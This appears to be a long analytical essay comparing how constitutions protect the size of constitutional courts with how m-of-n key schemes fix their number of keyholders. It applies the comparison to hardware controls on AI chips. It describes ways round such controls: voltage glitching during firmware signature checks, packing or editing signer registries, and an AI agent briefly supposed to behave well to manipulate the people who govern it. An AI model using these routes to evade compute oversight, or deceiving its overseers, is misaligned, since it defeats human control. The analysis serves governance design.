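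The sponsors were the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats, the Greens, the Free Democrats and one other member of parliament. They argued that the Basic Law should describe the court as fully as it describes the other main institutions of the state. They also wanted to keep the court out of day-to-day politics and prevent attacks on its independence like those in some other European countries. Sonja Eichwede, a Social Democrat quoted by the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, named Poland and Hungary as examples.

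Fixing a number makes sense only if it is unlikely to need changing soon, and the sponsors had some evidence on this. A commission set up in 1996 to find ways of reducing the German constitutional court's workload had considered structural changes and found senates of eight judges appropriate. The sponsors thought experience since then had confirmed that finding. The court itself (Bundesverfassungsgericht 2024) had no objection.

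According to Hamenstädt's *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, the Bundestag approved the amendment on 19 December 2024, three days after voting no confidence in Chancellor Olaf Scholz. The Bundesrat agreed the next day. This was a good moment to entrench the rules, because the main parties had long divided the court's appointments by consensus and none of them had control of the court to protect.

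### The two-thirds rule that stayed in ordinary law

Each chamber needs a two-thirds majority to elect a judge, but the amendment left that requirement in the statute on the court. An earlier draft by a working group of the federal and state governments (the Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe), *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes*, would have put it in the Basic Law. Schneider told the Bundestag in a statement that the court thought both sides of this debate had sound arguments.

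Suppose a party hostile to the court wins 40 per cent of the seats in the Bundestag. It can block every candidate, because nobody can reach the required two-thirds without its votes. While that requirement is in a statute, the other parties can lower it by simple majority and fill the vacancies. If it were in the Basic Law, the hostile party could block that change too. But if the party wins 51 per cent at the next election and the requirement is still in a statute, it can lower the requirement itself and choose the Bundestag's judges alone.

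The amendment makes a blockade less serious by allowing a statute to let the other chamber elect a successor, also by a two-thirds majority, if the first fails to do so in time. The sponsors introduced a companion bill to set this up. The fallback fails if a party can block elections in both chambers. But where it works, the other parties have less need to lower the two-thirds requirement, which strengthens the case for protecting it. A middle course would be to keep the requirement in a statute but let the Bundesrat veto any change to it.

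Even with this gap, fixing the number makes it much slower to outvote the incumbent judges. Before the amendment, a coalition with a simple majority in both chambers and no allies on the court could have lowered the election majority, added seventeen judges and outvoted the sixteen incumbents within weeks. It can still lower the election majority, but now it has to wait for vacancies. Sixteen judges with twelve-year terms leave at an average rate of about four every three years, so replacing nine of them would take nearly seven years if the vacancies came evenly. A government that wanted only to save its own laws would need about six years to replace four judges in each senate, because a senate that splits four to four cannot find a breach of the Basic Law. Either way, the coalition would probably have to win another federal election first.

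### Poland's fixed fifteen

Poland's constitution sets the number of judges on its Constitutional Tribunal at fifteen. The Law and Justice party (PiS) came to power in November 2015 with 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house. Amending the constitution takes two-thirds of the votes there and a majority in the Senate, so PiS could not add seats to the Tribunal. But the Sejm alone elects the judges, by an absolute majority. In *Constitutional Reset As the Only Choice* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Marcin Szwed calls this way of electing judges one of the constitution's most serious flaws.

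PiS disputed who held the existing seats. The outgoing Sejm had elected five judges in October, two of them for seats that would become vacant only after the new Sejm's term had begun. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of PiS, refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm declared all five elections void and elected five judges of its own, whom Duda swore in. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original five elections had been valid, so three of the PiS judges had taken seats that already belonged to someone else. The Tribunal's president gave cases only to the other two, which left him with twelve working judges.

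In December 2015 parliament raised the quorum for the full Tribunal to thirteen of its fifteen judges. The twelve undisputed judges could reach it only by admitting at least one of the disputed three. The Venice Commission (2016) saw an "intrinsic link" between the rule and the dispute over membership. The Tribunal struck the rule down in March 2016, but the government refused to publish the ruling. When the Tribunal president's term ended that December, his successor admitted all three, and PiS elected more judges as ordinary vacancies arose.

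PiS never tried to add a sixteenth seat, so the constitutional clause may well have stopped an enlargement. It didn't stop the capture, because a simple majority in the Sejm could elect judges and change the quorum. (It is possible that PiS would have chosen this route anyway, since it already had vacancies to fight over.)

Fixing the number of judges in Poland's constitution forced PiS into a breach that an outside court could identify. Hungary's four additional judges took their seats under a valid constitutional amendment, whereas three of Poland's sat in seats that the Tribunal had said were taken. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that a Tribunal panel that included one of those three was not a tribunal established by law, although the ruling did not give anyone back a seat.

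Germany is better protected, because electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority and two chambers share the elections. But the new text still leaves the court's organisation and procedure, including the quorum, largely to ordinary law, so a simple majority could attempt something similar to Poland's change of December 2015.

### Protecting the rule that protects the number

Suppose a constitution fixes a court at nine judges and requires a two-thirds vote of parliament to change that number. If a simple majority can repeal the two-thirds requirement, it can do that first and then add four judges. Lawyers call the number singly entrenched in this case, and doubly entrenched if repealing the requirement also takes two-thirds.

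*Does Content Count?* (Oakley, 2024) describes an example of single entrenchment in New Zealand. Six electoral rules, including the voting age and the length of parliament's term, can be changed only with 75 per cent of the votes in parliament or a majority in a referendum. The section that sets this requirement is not itself entrenched, partly because its drafters in 1956 wanted to avoid a court having to decide what would happen if a later parliament overturned it.

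Yet parliaments have obeyed the rule. In 1975 New Zealand's Speaker ruled that a change carried by a simple majority had failed because it needed 75 per cent. Courts might also refuse to accept the two-step route. In a British case about the Parliament Act 1911, Lord Nicholls thought an express limit carried an implied ban on "achieving the same result by two steps rather than one". New Zealand's courts have not settled whether they would enforce the 75 per cent rule.

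A New South Wales law required voters' approval to abolish the state's upper house, and the same approval to repeal that requirement. The High Court of Australia (1931) held by three votes to two that the state's parliament had to comply. The Privy Council in London, then the highest court of appeal, reached the same result.

Double entrenchment leads to a regress, because a second clause that protects the number needs a third to protect it, and so on. Drafters usually end the chain by making the protecting clause apply to itself. Suber, in *Omnipotence and Immutability*, argues that requiring a special majority does little good unless the clause requiring it is at least as hard to change as the number. Suber notes that company charters follow this advice much more often than constitutions do.

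The philosopher Alf Ross objected that a rule cannot logically apply to itself. Suber replies that legal validity depends on what a legal system accepts, and forty-seven American states have amended their own amendment clauses. That seems right, but it also means the protection depends on judges and officials being willing to uphold it. New Mexico's constitution says that only a special convention can change one section of its amendment article. As Suber recounts in *Entrenchment, Self-Entrenchment, and Disentrenchment of the Amendment Clause Itself*, an attorney general concluded in 1965 that an ordinary amendment had indirectly changed that section. A successor disagreed, but advised in 1970 that voters could repeal the protecting clause without a convention. Three attempts to repeal it failed at the polls.

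### Enlarging the body that has to consent

A clause that is hard to repeal can still fail if a government can change who votes on amending it. South Africa's founding constitution protected the voting rights of people in the Cape whom the law classed as Coloured, mostly people of mixed descent. Removing those rights or repealing the protection required a two-thirds vote of both houses of parliament sitting together. The National Party, which was building apartheid, tried to remove the rights by simple majority in 1951, and the country's highest court struck the law down. In 1952 parliament tried to make itself a court that could overrule the judges, and they struck that down too. Later attempts to win over enough opposition members also failed.

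In South Africa, a simple majority could change the size of the Senate. In 1955 the government introduced a bill to raise it from 48 seats to 89 (Press, *Senate Bill Dispute in South Africa*, 1955). The law also replaced proportional representation with a system in which the largest party in each province took all of its seats. In *The Senate Farce* (1959), a hostile account, the journalist Stanley Uys counts 30 government senators out of 48 before the change and 78 out of 90 after it, though other accounts differ by a few seats. The government's share of a joint sitting rose from about 60 per cent to about 70, which was enough to remove the protected voting rights in 1956.

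The government had also enlarged the highest court to eleven judges in case the court objected to the new Senate. This proved unnecessary, because the court upheld the Senate with only one judge dissenting. The majority held that parliament had the power to change the Senate and that its motives were irrelevant. Delaware's judges, by contrast, examine why a company's directors added seats.

The South African clause therefore needed a protected Senate as well as a protected amendment procedure. Germany's Basic Law partly guards against this risk by fixing each state's number of votes in the Bundesrat, but an ordinary statute sets the voting system for the Bundestag. A majority could try to rewrite that statute so that a modest share of the vote produces two-thirds of the seats, although the Constitutional Court could review the change.

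Some constitutions try to end the regress by putting certain matters beyond amendment. Courts in several countries, including India and Turkey, can strike down amendments that affect such matters, according to *Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability*. The Basic Law protects some matters in this way, but not the number of judges.

### The case for leaving the number easier to change

An unchangeable number would be a bad idea, because founders can get it wrong. Germany's Constitutional Court opened in 1951 with twelve judges in each senate. Parliament reduced this to ten and then, in 1963, to eight, each time by ordinary law. If the founders had written twenty-four judges into the Basic Law, each cut would have needed a two-thirds vote in both chambers, and a minority could have demanded something in return. Faults last longer when a constitution is harder to amend, and *The Expressive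 Function of Constitutional Amendment Rules* treats correcting them as an essential purpose of amendment procedures.

A more basic objection is that entrenchment lets today's majority bind a later one. Under the traditional British doctrine, which New Zealand inherited, no parliament can do this. In November 2022 New Zealand's parliament voted to require a 60 per cent majority for any future privatisation of water services, then reversed itself within weeks after heavy criticism. Oakley argues that special majorities should protect only the rules that keep representative democracy working, not one side's policy.

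The size of a constitutional court deserves protection more than water policy does, because the court decides whether a majority has broken the rules that constrain it. To guard against one party binding its successors, New Zealand's parliament sensibly requires that a proposal to set a 75 per cent threshold for future changes itself pass by 75 per cent. If a simple majority could set such a threshold, it could enlarge a court and then make the enlargement nearly impossible to undo.

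The most serious objection to fixing the number is that it can lock in a captured court. The Peerage Bill of 1719 would have preserved the existing majority in the House of Lords, and a fixed number of judges can do the same for a court. A coalition opposed to PiS has governed Poland since December 2023, but it lacks the votes to amend the constitution, so it can't add seats to the Tribunal. According to Szwed, the Tribunal declared the coalition's change to the law on the council that nominates judges unconstitutional, and told the coalition to stop when it tried to elect council members under the old law. The government now refuses to carry out the Tribunal's judgments, so often nobody can check whether its actions are lawful.

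The fixed number of seats is probably only a small part of Poland's problem. Even if an ordinary statute could add seats, the Tribunal could declare that statute unconstitutional, as it did with the coalition's new law on the Tribunal. Venezuela's opposition faced the same obstacle in 2016, although the country's constitution did not fix the number of seats.

Szwed favours a "constitutional reset", in which an amendment would end the sitting judges' terms and change how parliament elects their successors. One Polish proposal would have the Sejm, the Senate and the president each choose some of the judges, so that no single majority could choose the whole bench. That proposal has little chance of passing. In 2024 the Venice Commission opposed a draft amendment that would have removed the sitting judges. It saw no pressing need, because the Sejm could already elect many new ones as terms ended,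 and it feared that later governments would abuse the precedent.

Waiting for vacancies is a reasonable answer to lock-in when new judges can take their seats. In Poland it has become doubtful that they can, since the Tribunal has ruled that the president doesn't have to swear in judges the coalition elected.

The Venice Commission offers a more flexible way to protect the membership of electoral commissions. In the Council of Europe's *Rule of Law Checklist*, it recommends either putting membership above ordinary law or leaving it unchanged during the year before an election. Exceptions include changes that meet international standards and that government and opposition agree on after wide public consultation. A similar one-year freeze for courts would stop a last-minute enlargement, but it would not have stopped Hungary's, which came three years before the next election.

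## How a key scheme stores and changes its number of holders

Anyone can look up how many judges a constitution or statute gives a court. The number of holders in an m-of-n key scheme can be harder to find, and in some schemes nobody can check it. How easily the number can be checked depends on whether the designers split one key into shares or gave each holder a separate key and kept a list of valid keys.

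### Splitting one key into shares

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known way of splitting a key. It uses the fact that two points fix a straight line, while many lines pass through a single point. The dealer, who sets up the scheme, chooses a line whose height at x = 0 is the secret, then gives each holder one point on it.

In a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of the three holders can recover the secret. For example, a dealer can use the line f(x) = 5 + 3x modulo 17, where "modulo 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The secret is f(0) = 5, and the holders receive the shares (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). The holders of (1, 8) and (2, 11) can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its height at x = 0 must be 8 − 3 = 5. One holder alone learns nothing about the secret, because each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one line through (1, 8).

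But the line doesn't stop at x = 3. At x = 4 its height is 17, which leaves a remainder of 0, so (4, 0) is a fourth share and works as well as the others. The dealer can compute it, and so can any two holders, because their two points give them the whole line. The third holder doesn't have to agree and can't detect the new share, since (1, 8) would look the same with three holders or ten. (Modulo 17 the shares run out at sixteen, but real schemes use numbers so large that this limit doesn't matter.)

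The threshold is harder to change because it depends on the shape of the curve. It takes two points to determine a line, three to determine a parabola, and m to determine a polynomial of degree m − 1. Adding shares doesn't change the threshold, so once somebody holds the extra share (4, 0), blocking the use of the key takes three refusals instead of two.

In the simplest version, two holders who pool their shares both know the secret from then on and no longer need anyone's help, which is a bigger worry for the other holders than an extra share. Many systems avoid this by combining the shares inside a sealed machine, and cryptographers have protocols for issuing a new share without revealing the secret. An extra share matters more in such a system, because it changes who can act together while the secret stays hidden.

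Holders who suspect an extra share exists can cancel it without changing the secret. They add a random line that passes through zero, say 6x, which turns 5 + 3x into 5 + 9x. Their new shares are (1, 14), (2, 6) and (3, 15). Anyone who combines the stray share (4, 0) with the new share (1, 14) gets 13 instead of 5. This works only if the holders destroy their old shares, because (4, 0) and a forgotten copy of (1, 8) still give 5. Similarly, the dealer can raise the threshold by moving the secret onto a parabola and issuing new shares, but two people who kept points from the old line can still recover the secret.

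### A list of accepted signers

In a multi-signature scheme, each holder has a private key for signing and a matching public key that others use to check the signature. A device stores a signer list of n accepted public keys and the number of signatures it requires. Two holders can't add a third through computation alone, because someone has to edit the list.

A proposal for AI chips shows how a key scheme might change its number of holders. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a security system called flexHEG, which puts an AI chip and a small "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor monitors what goes in and out of the chip, and could enforce rules such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. The power to set the rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states.

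The rules are part of the processor's firmware, its low-level software, so whoever can approve a firmware update can change them. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, give the approval check as a short piece of pseudocode:

1. The device computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the whole update file.
2. It goes through the signatures one by one, skipping any from a signer who is not on the list or whose valid signature it has already counted.
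3. It checks each remaining signature against that signer's public key.
4. It accepts the update once it has counted the required number of valid signers, and rejects the update if it runs out of signatures first.

The device stores a list of holders and the number of them required, but it never calculates n, the total number of holders. Adding holders to the list therefore doesn't raise the required number unless someone changes that number too.

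An approved update can change the list, the required number or the checking procedure. Suppose nine organisations hold one key each and an update needs five signatures. One organisation persuades four others to sign an update that adds four keys, all under its control. It then has five of the thirteen keys, enough to approve every later update alone, including further changes to the list.

In this design the keyholders approve any change to their own number, so five of the nine could have stopped the enlargement by refusing to sign. Judges get no such vote when a parliament adds seats to their court, unless they review the law.

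Current holders might sign an update that lengthens the signer list, even if they opposed the change, because it came with something they needed. The hash covers the whole file, so a holder can't approve an urgent security fix and reject the longer list that comes with it. Turkey's voters had a similar problem in 2010, when they had to accept a larger Constitutional Court to get the other amendments. Petrie and Aarne suggest that different kinds of update could need different numbers of signatures, with perhaps a supermajority for changes to the whole system and fewer for adjusting a setting within a fixed range. Designers could also set a separate requirement for changes to the signer list.

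The list also counts keys rather than people. In the pseudocode, which is only a sketch, a holder could count twice if the same public key appeared under two names. That is easy to fix, but software cannot detect from two different keys that one organisation controls both.

Each chip has its own copy of the list, so an enlargement takes effect on a chip only when that chip installs the update. Petrie and Aarne think voluntary updates would be enough if flexHEG only reported how owners used their chips. If it also enforced rules, they propose licences that expire and specify the oldest firmware version a chip may run. With three-month licences, an owner could keep using the old list for up to three months. The chip must also block a return to earlier firmware, or somebody could restore a list that included signers the others had removed.

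### Four systems that already change their membership

Engineers have had to solve this problem in several systems. The Update Framework is a specification for distributing software updates safely even if an attacker steals some of the signing keys. Safe is software for shared cryptocurrency accounts on the Ethereum blockchain. The internet's root key protects the system that turns names into network addresses. Raft, an algorithm that Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout published in 2014, keeps several copies of a database in agreement.

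| System | Where the number of holders is | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | A signed file that users' devices download | Enough holders from the old list, plus enough from the new one |
| Shared blockchain account | A public list on the blockchain | The current owners, at the current threshold |
| Internet root key | The operator's policy documents | A committee of the operator and its parent organisation |
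| Raft database | A list that each server stores | An administrator, once majorities of the old and new servers have recorded the change |

The Update Framework, which secures software updates, uses a "root" file that lists the keys and the number of signatures required. Version 8 of the file can replace version 7 only if it has enough signatures from version 7's keys to meet version 7's requirement, and enough from version 8's keys to meet version 8's. The old keys' signatures show that the existing holders consent, while the new keys' signatures show that enough people on the new list can sign, which guards against a list full of lost or mistyped keys. Devices must go through every version in order, so nobody can skip a change or bring back an old list.

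The same signature can count towards both requirements. If three of five holders add keys for three allies and leave the threshold at three, their three signatures are enough under both the old list and the new one. The double check therefore does not stop this kind of enlargement. It makes a difference if the new file raises the threshold or drops some of the people who signed.

Thresholds can be low in practice. A contributor to *The issue of Root key loss and trust chain reconstruction*, a 2023 mailing-list discussion, said that most organisations have about five root keys and require two or three signatures. With five keys and a threshold of two, two people could sign a new file that left out the other three. Removing keys takes the same two signatures as adding them, so the two wouldn't need to add keys to outvote their colleagues.

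**Shared accounts.** Safe accounts store their owners and threshold publicly on the blockchain. The function that adds an owner, described in Safe's *addOwnerWithThreshold*, also takes a threshold as an input, so the owners have to specify the threshold every time they add someone. They can still set it too low. If three of five owners add a sixth and leave the threshold at three, any three owners can spend the money without the other three.

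Safe's *swapOwner* function replaces one owner with another without changing the number of owners or the threshold. Safe's function list also includes separate functions for removing an owner and changing the threshold. All of these changes normally need the same number of approvals as a payment.

However, owners can enable "modules", add-on programs that make transactions without any owner's signature. A badly written or malicious module could add an owner by itself, whatever the threshold. To find out who can change the number of owners, an outsider would have to read the code of every enabled module as well as the list of owners.

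Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the non-profit ICANN, operates the internet's root key. It keeps the key in secure hardware at two sites, each with seven outside volunteers called crypto officers. Three of the seven must take part before anyone can use the key there. Seven other volunteers hold shares that protect a backup, and restoring it takes five of them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) bars anyone affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, which maintains the root zone, from all of these roles.

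The backup uses secret sharing, with a hardware device rather than a person as the dealer. The device generates the key that encrypts the backup and exports it in shares, and IANA's policy forbids any one person or organisation from ever holding the whole key. Each year the share holders have to prove that they still have their shares, which can reveal a missing share but not an extra one.

The volunteers have no vote on how many of them there are. A committee of PTI and ICANN representatives can change the numbers by amending the documents that set them. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) commits the committee to giving public notice of important changes but allows it to make urgent security changes immediately. The operator selects the volunteers and can dismiss officers who go a year without attending a ceremony, according to IANA's *Criteria for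 Trusted Community Representatives*.

The number of positions has nevertheless stayed at twenty-one since 2010, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, although only four of the original holders remain. All seven officers at the eastern site joined between 2022 and 2025. An operator that wanted compliant officers could therefore get them through ordinary turnover, without adding any posts. This would be slow, because the operator retires at most one long-serving officer at each regular ceremony. The remaining officers would also be there to watch.

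The operator chose the numbers to make collusion unlikely. ICANN puts the chance of finding a complete group willing to collude below one in a million, assuming that 5 per cent of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. A complete group for using the key includes at least four staff members and three officers. For the officers alone, the chance that at least three of seven are dishonest is about 0.4 per cent. If there were fourteen officers and the requirement stayed at three, the chance would be about 3 per cent, even if nobody was trying to pack the group. The calculation also assumes that each person's honesty is independent of the others', which would be false if somebody picked the officers for their loyalty.

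**Databases.** A Raft database runs on several servers, and a change to the data counts once a majority of them have recorded it. Adding servers is risky because they don't all switch to the new membership list at the same moment. Suppose a cluster grows from three servers to five. Two of the original three may still be using the old list, on which two servers are a majority. The third original server and the two new ones may already be using the new list, on which three are a majority. The two groups have no server in common, so they could record contradictory changes.

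Ongaro and Ousterhout solve this with a transitional stage in which every decision needs a majority of the old list of servers and, separately, a majority of the new list. Once both majorities have recorded the transition, the cluster can move to the new list alone. Some versions of Raft add one server at a time instead, which is safe because any majority of n servers shares at least one member with any majority of n + 1.

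The joint rule would have blocked the six new seats on the nine-member council where the enlarger has two allies, because the enlarger would have had eight of fifteen votes on the new council but only two of nine on the old one. That protection would end once the transition was complete, because the old majority would no longer vote separately. Raft also deals with servers that crash or fall behind, not ones that disagree. A working server records whatever list the administrator sends it, so the joint majorities keep the data consistent but don't show that anyone consented.

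### What exists for AI chips in 2026

No AI chip on the market is known to require approval from several independent parties. Ansari's April 2026 survey found no prototype of joint control over training runs. It also rated many related controls, some of which are in the table.

| Control | Rating in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cloud companies suspending a customer's access | Already deployable |
| Estimating a chip's location from signal delays | Near-term, needing engineering but no basic research |
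| Tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations | Needs research and development |
| flexHEG processors that prove how a chip was used | Needs research and development |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Needs research and development |
| Joint cryptographic approval of training runs | Speculative |

Some parts of such a scheme already exist. Nvidia's H100, a chip for training and running AI models, checks the signature on its firmware when it starts, can report its configuration to an outsider in a form that is hard to fake, and has counters for the operations it performs. Intel sells processors with features that customers unlock by buying a licence. But a single company controls the signatures in these products, so n, the number of holders, is effectively one. The company may require several employees to agree before anyone uses its signing key, but the chip cannot check that they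 did.

The Update Framework and Safe both have working rules for counting signatures, but it is much harder to protect the signature check from someone who owns the chip and can open it. Petrie and Aarne describe a common attack in which someone replaces the firmware and then disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. If the attack works, the chip accepts the false update no matter how many signers are on its list. FlexHEG therefore needs its secure enclosure as much as a good voting rule.

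In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne set a goal of having flexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They outlined a development programme costing between $10 million and $100 million, and thought deployment could follow within two to four years if the system proved easy to add to existing hardware. Building it into new chips would take longer. They estimated that such chips would replace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer began serious work. Ansari cites a similar estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. On that estimate, if leading chip firms began at the end of 2026, the controls would come into widespread use between about mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Anything beyond early or partial versions of flexHEG now looks unachievable by 2027.

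Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across each chip. Each block controls a small but essential part of the chip's work and halts that part unless it keeps receiving valid licences. To get a licence, a block generates a random number, and an authoriser signs a reply that works only for that number, so nobody can reuse an old licence. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, and 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1 per cent of a chip like the H100. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits.

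The blocks check licences against public keys that the manufacturer builds permanently into the circuits. Petrie leaves open who should authorise use, and treats approval by several parties as a later extension. The number of approvers could end up in very different places:

- If the chip contains one public key and several governments hold shares of the matching private key, n is outside the chip. The chip works the same way whether seven governments hold shares or seventy.
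- If the chip contains nine public keys and counts signatures, n stays at nine for the life of the chip. Nobody can add a tenth key, but nobody can replace a stolen one either.

Even a permanent list would fix n only for existing chips. Petrie suggests giving different batches of chips different keys, to limit the damage if someone steals one. A manufacturer could use the same method to put a longer list in its next generation of chips. The research group Epoch AI, in an estimate cited by Petrie and Aarne, puts the time for a new generation to make the previous one obsolete for frontier AI development at about 2.7 to 3.9 years. The original nine keyholders would still control the old chips, but most of the computing power useful for frontier AI development would soon be in chips with the longer list.

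## Whether the number of keyholders needs the same protection as the keyholders

A manufacturer that ships new chips with a longer signer list takes control away from the nine original keyholders without removing any of them, much as parliaments have done to judges. The case for protecting the number of holders, n, as strongly as the holders themselves has three premises:

1. A scheme protects its holders from removal so that nobody can manufacture approval by getting rid of those who refuse.
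2. Adding holders can manufacture approval too.
3. A protection is only as strong as the easiest way around it.

If all three are true, it makes little sense to guard the keyholders closely but leave their number, n, in a file that somebody can easily edit.

### Testing the premises

The first premise isn't quite right for a scheme with a fixed threshold. Suppose a government controls four keys in a 5-of-9 scheme and deletes the other five. The device still requires five signatures, but only four keys remain, so nobody can approve anything. Deleting holders can block approvals, but to approve something on its own the government needs a new key on its side, either in a deleted holder's place or in addition to the existing nine. Rules against new keys therefore matter more here than rules against removal, which makes the case for protecting the number of keyholders a little stronger than the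 premise suggests.

The second premise depends on whether the threshold, m, rises when keyholders are added. If m stays fixed, adding a keyholder helps the government as much as replacing one, so the government needs one new key either way. If m rises in proportion to n, adding a keyholder helps less than replacing one, and only a third as much under a two-thirds rule.

A proportional threshold therefore seems to justify weaker protection for n, the number of keyholders, but only if each addition is difficult. A government that adds twelve judges has to find twelve willing lawyers, whereas a computer can generate twelve keys in under a second, and one signed file can add them all. Requiring more additions gives protection only if someone checks that every new key belongs to a separate and independent holder.

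*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) proposes a system in which the people affected by an AI agent spend a special currency to vote for or against running it. If enough support remains after subtracting the opposition, the system releases a signed licence for a set amount of compute. To reward broad support over wealth, each side's score is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. The result can depend on checking that each name belongs to a different person, because splitting a contribution equally among several names multiplies its weight by the number of names. In the paper's example, five supporters give 4 units each and score 100, while a lone objector gives 36 units and scores 36. If the objector entered under three names with 12 units each, the opposition would score 108 and the agent would stop.

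Chandra and colleagues assume that something outside their model verifies that all the participants are different people. That verification would not solve what they call the central open problem, that the agent might manipulate the people who govern it. Those people judge the agent partly by its past behaviour, so it could behave well to win their votes.

The third premise needs care because some schemes are designed to block actions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes the check before a rocket launch, in which every station has to answer and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. Adding friendly stations can't override a no-go, though it could prevent a launch. Someone who wants to launch against the engineers' advice has to remove or replace the station that objects, so the stations need more protection than their number does.

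The opposite happens when one signature is enough to approve. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider an operating licence for AI chips that any one of several major states could sign. Disabling a user's chips would require all those states to agree, so a single added signer could keep the chips running against the wishes of all the others.

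### When an outside body sets the number

A legislature, company, treaty secretariat or chip maker that sets the number of keyholders can add enough new ones to outvote the incumbents without interfering with them or getting their signatures. Even strong protection for the incumbents doesn't prevent this. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the factory configures the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. The approvers can veto any later update, but whoever controls assembly could put a different list of keys into the next batch of chips without an update.

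Claims about how hard a scheme is to capture often assume that the list of keyholders is fixed. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on halting AI agents, holds that an attacker must compromise at least k distinct keyholders at once to capture a k-of-n scheme. The researchers registered three keyholders, Alice, Bob and Carol, and generated 1,000 decisions for each of seven scenarios. In one scenario, a decision needs two signatures, and an attacker who has Alice's key forges Bob's signature with a key that isn't in the registry. The system should reject the forgery.

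None of the seven scenarios adds a fourth keyholder. An attacker who could edit the registry could register the forging key under a new name instead of imitating Bob, then sign with that key and Alice's. Both signatures would be valid, though only one of the three original keyholders had been compromised. The claim holds if nobody can change the registry, so the scheme's security depends on who can edit it.

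For AI chips, the editor might be a single company or state. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) warns that hardware controls owned by one vendor or country could entrench the dominant companies and recreate the imbalances of power they were meant to limit. Ansari expects many states to reject a remote off-switch for a similar reason. Requiring several independent jurisdictions to agree before anyone disables a chip would spread this power, but Ansari found that nobody had designed such an arrangement in detail.

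An obvious response is to let the keyholders decide how many of them there should be. The outside body would no longer control the number, but the keyholders' voting rule would become more important.

### When any five holders can change the number

Suppose any five of the nine keyholders can approve an update, including one that adds keyholders. Five of them add five allies and leave the threshold at five. The newcomers can now approve updates on their own. Blocking an update takes ten refusals out of fourteen, up from five out of nine, so the original nine could not block one even if they all came to regret the change and refused together.

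The five can already approve whatever they like, but enlargement means they no longer all have to keep agreeing. Before it, if one of them changes their mind, the other four have too few signatures to act. Afterwards the group has ten keys and can lose any five and still act. A brief agreement produced by panic, a bribe or a short-lived political alliance therefore turns into lasting control. The five also take a risk, because the newcomers can act without them.

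In many schemes, if five of nine keyholders can add new holders, they can also remove the other four. The rules then protect the number of holders and the holders themselves equally, but five colluding holders can defeat both protections, so equal protection is not enough. A change to the list of holders affects every later decision, so it should require more agreement than an ordinary decision.

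Comparisons with parliaments can hide this problem. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a module that loads governance rules for an AI system only after checking their signatures, and suggests requiring M of N authorised people to sign, like a parliamentary majority. The comparison works while N stays the same. If a parliament grows from 100 members to 150, a majority rises from 51 to 76, but an M stored as the number 51 stays at 51 until somebody changes it. At that size, 51 people are only about a third of the members.

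### When a change takes more than five

If changing the list of keyholders requires the agreement of seven of the nine, five can no longer pack the scheme, and any three can block an addition. But a higher requirement also makes it more likely that lost keys or stubborn holders will prevent changes that everyone else needs.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research held an online election in which three trustees each had part of the key, and all three parts were needed to decrypt the result. One trustee, Moti Yung, permanently lost his part, and the association had to void the election, according to Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. Requiring all three parts was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding to fix the result or read individual votes. For the rerun, the association replaced Yung and required only two of the three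 parts, the journalist Turner reported. It accepted some risk of collusion to reduce the risk from a lost key.

Requiring seven of nine signatures would cope fairly well with accidents. If each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unable to sign, all nine can sign only 63 per cent of the time, but at least seven can sign more than 99 per cent of the time.

Deliberate refusals are harder to handle. A holder whose signature is essential can demand something in return for it, or may want the change to fail. Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly finds a way around the rules on its own chips and then refuses to sign any changes to them. The other states would remain bound, giving the hold-out an advantage that grew over time.

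### Unanimous approval or a vote among states

Aarne and Petrie compare two ways for states to approve new rules for AI chips. In the first, a small set of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign every update. In the second, each state has one or more votes, and an update needs m of the n votes. Large companies might also negotiate votes.

A key advantage claimed for the approver model is that any approver can block rules that serve one group's political goals. The model also resists packing, because each new approver adds a veto without weakening the existing ones. No number of friendly newcomers can force through an update that one of the original approvers opposes.

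The drawback is that the most risk-tolerant approver decides how cautious the system is, because no restriction can pass without its signature. Adding approvers makes this worse, since a new one may tolerate more risk than any of the existing ones. It also slows negotiations, possibly too much for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

The voting model lets a large majority overrule one state. Aarne and Petrie accept that this could be useful against concentrated power, but a majority could also target a state, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mostly by that state. They therefore expect each major state to insist on enough votes to block new rules by itself, which would in effect make it an approver. For this reason, they concentrate on the approver model. They give the number of votes such a state would need as n − k, but the correct number is n − k + 1. In a 5-of-9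 scheme, n − k is four, and a state with four votes would have no veto because the other five holders could still approve.

A state with just enough votes to block an update can lose its veto when new members join. Suppose there are 100 votes, an update needs 67, and one state has 34. The others then admit new members with ten votes between them. Blocking now takes 44 votes if the requirement stays at 67, or 37 if it rises proportionally, to 74. Either way, the state keeps its 34 votes but loses its veto. It should have bargained over the total number of votes as well as its own.

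### Updates that expire

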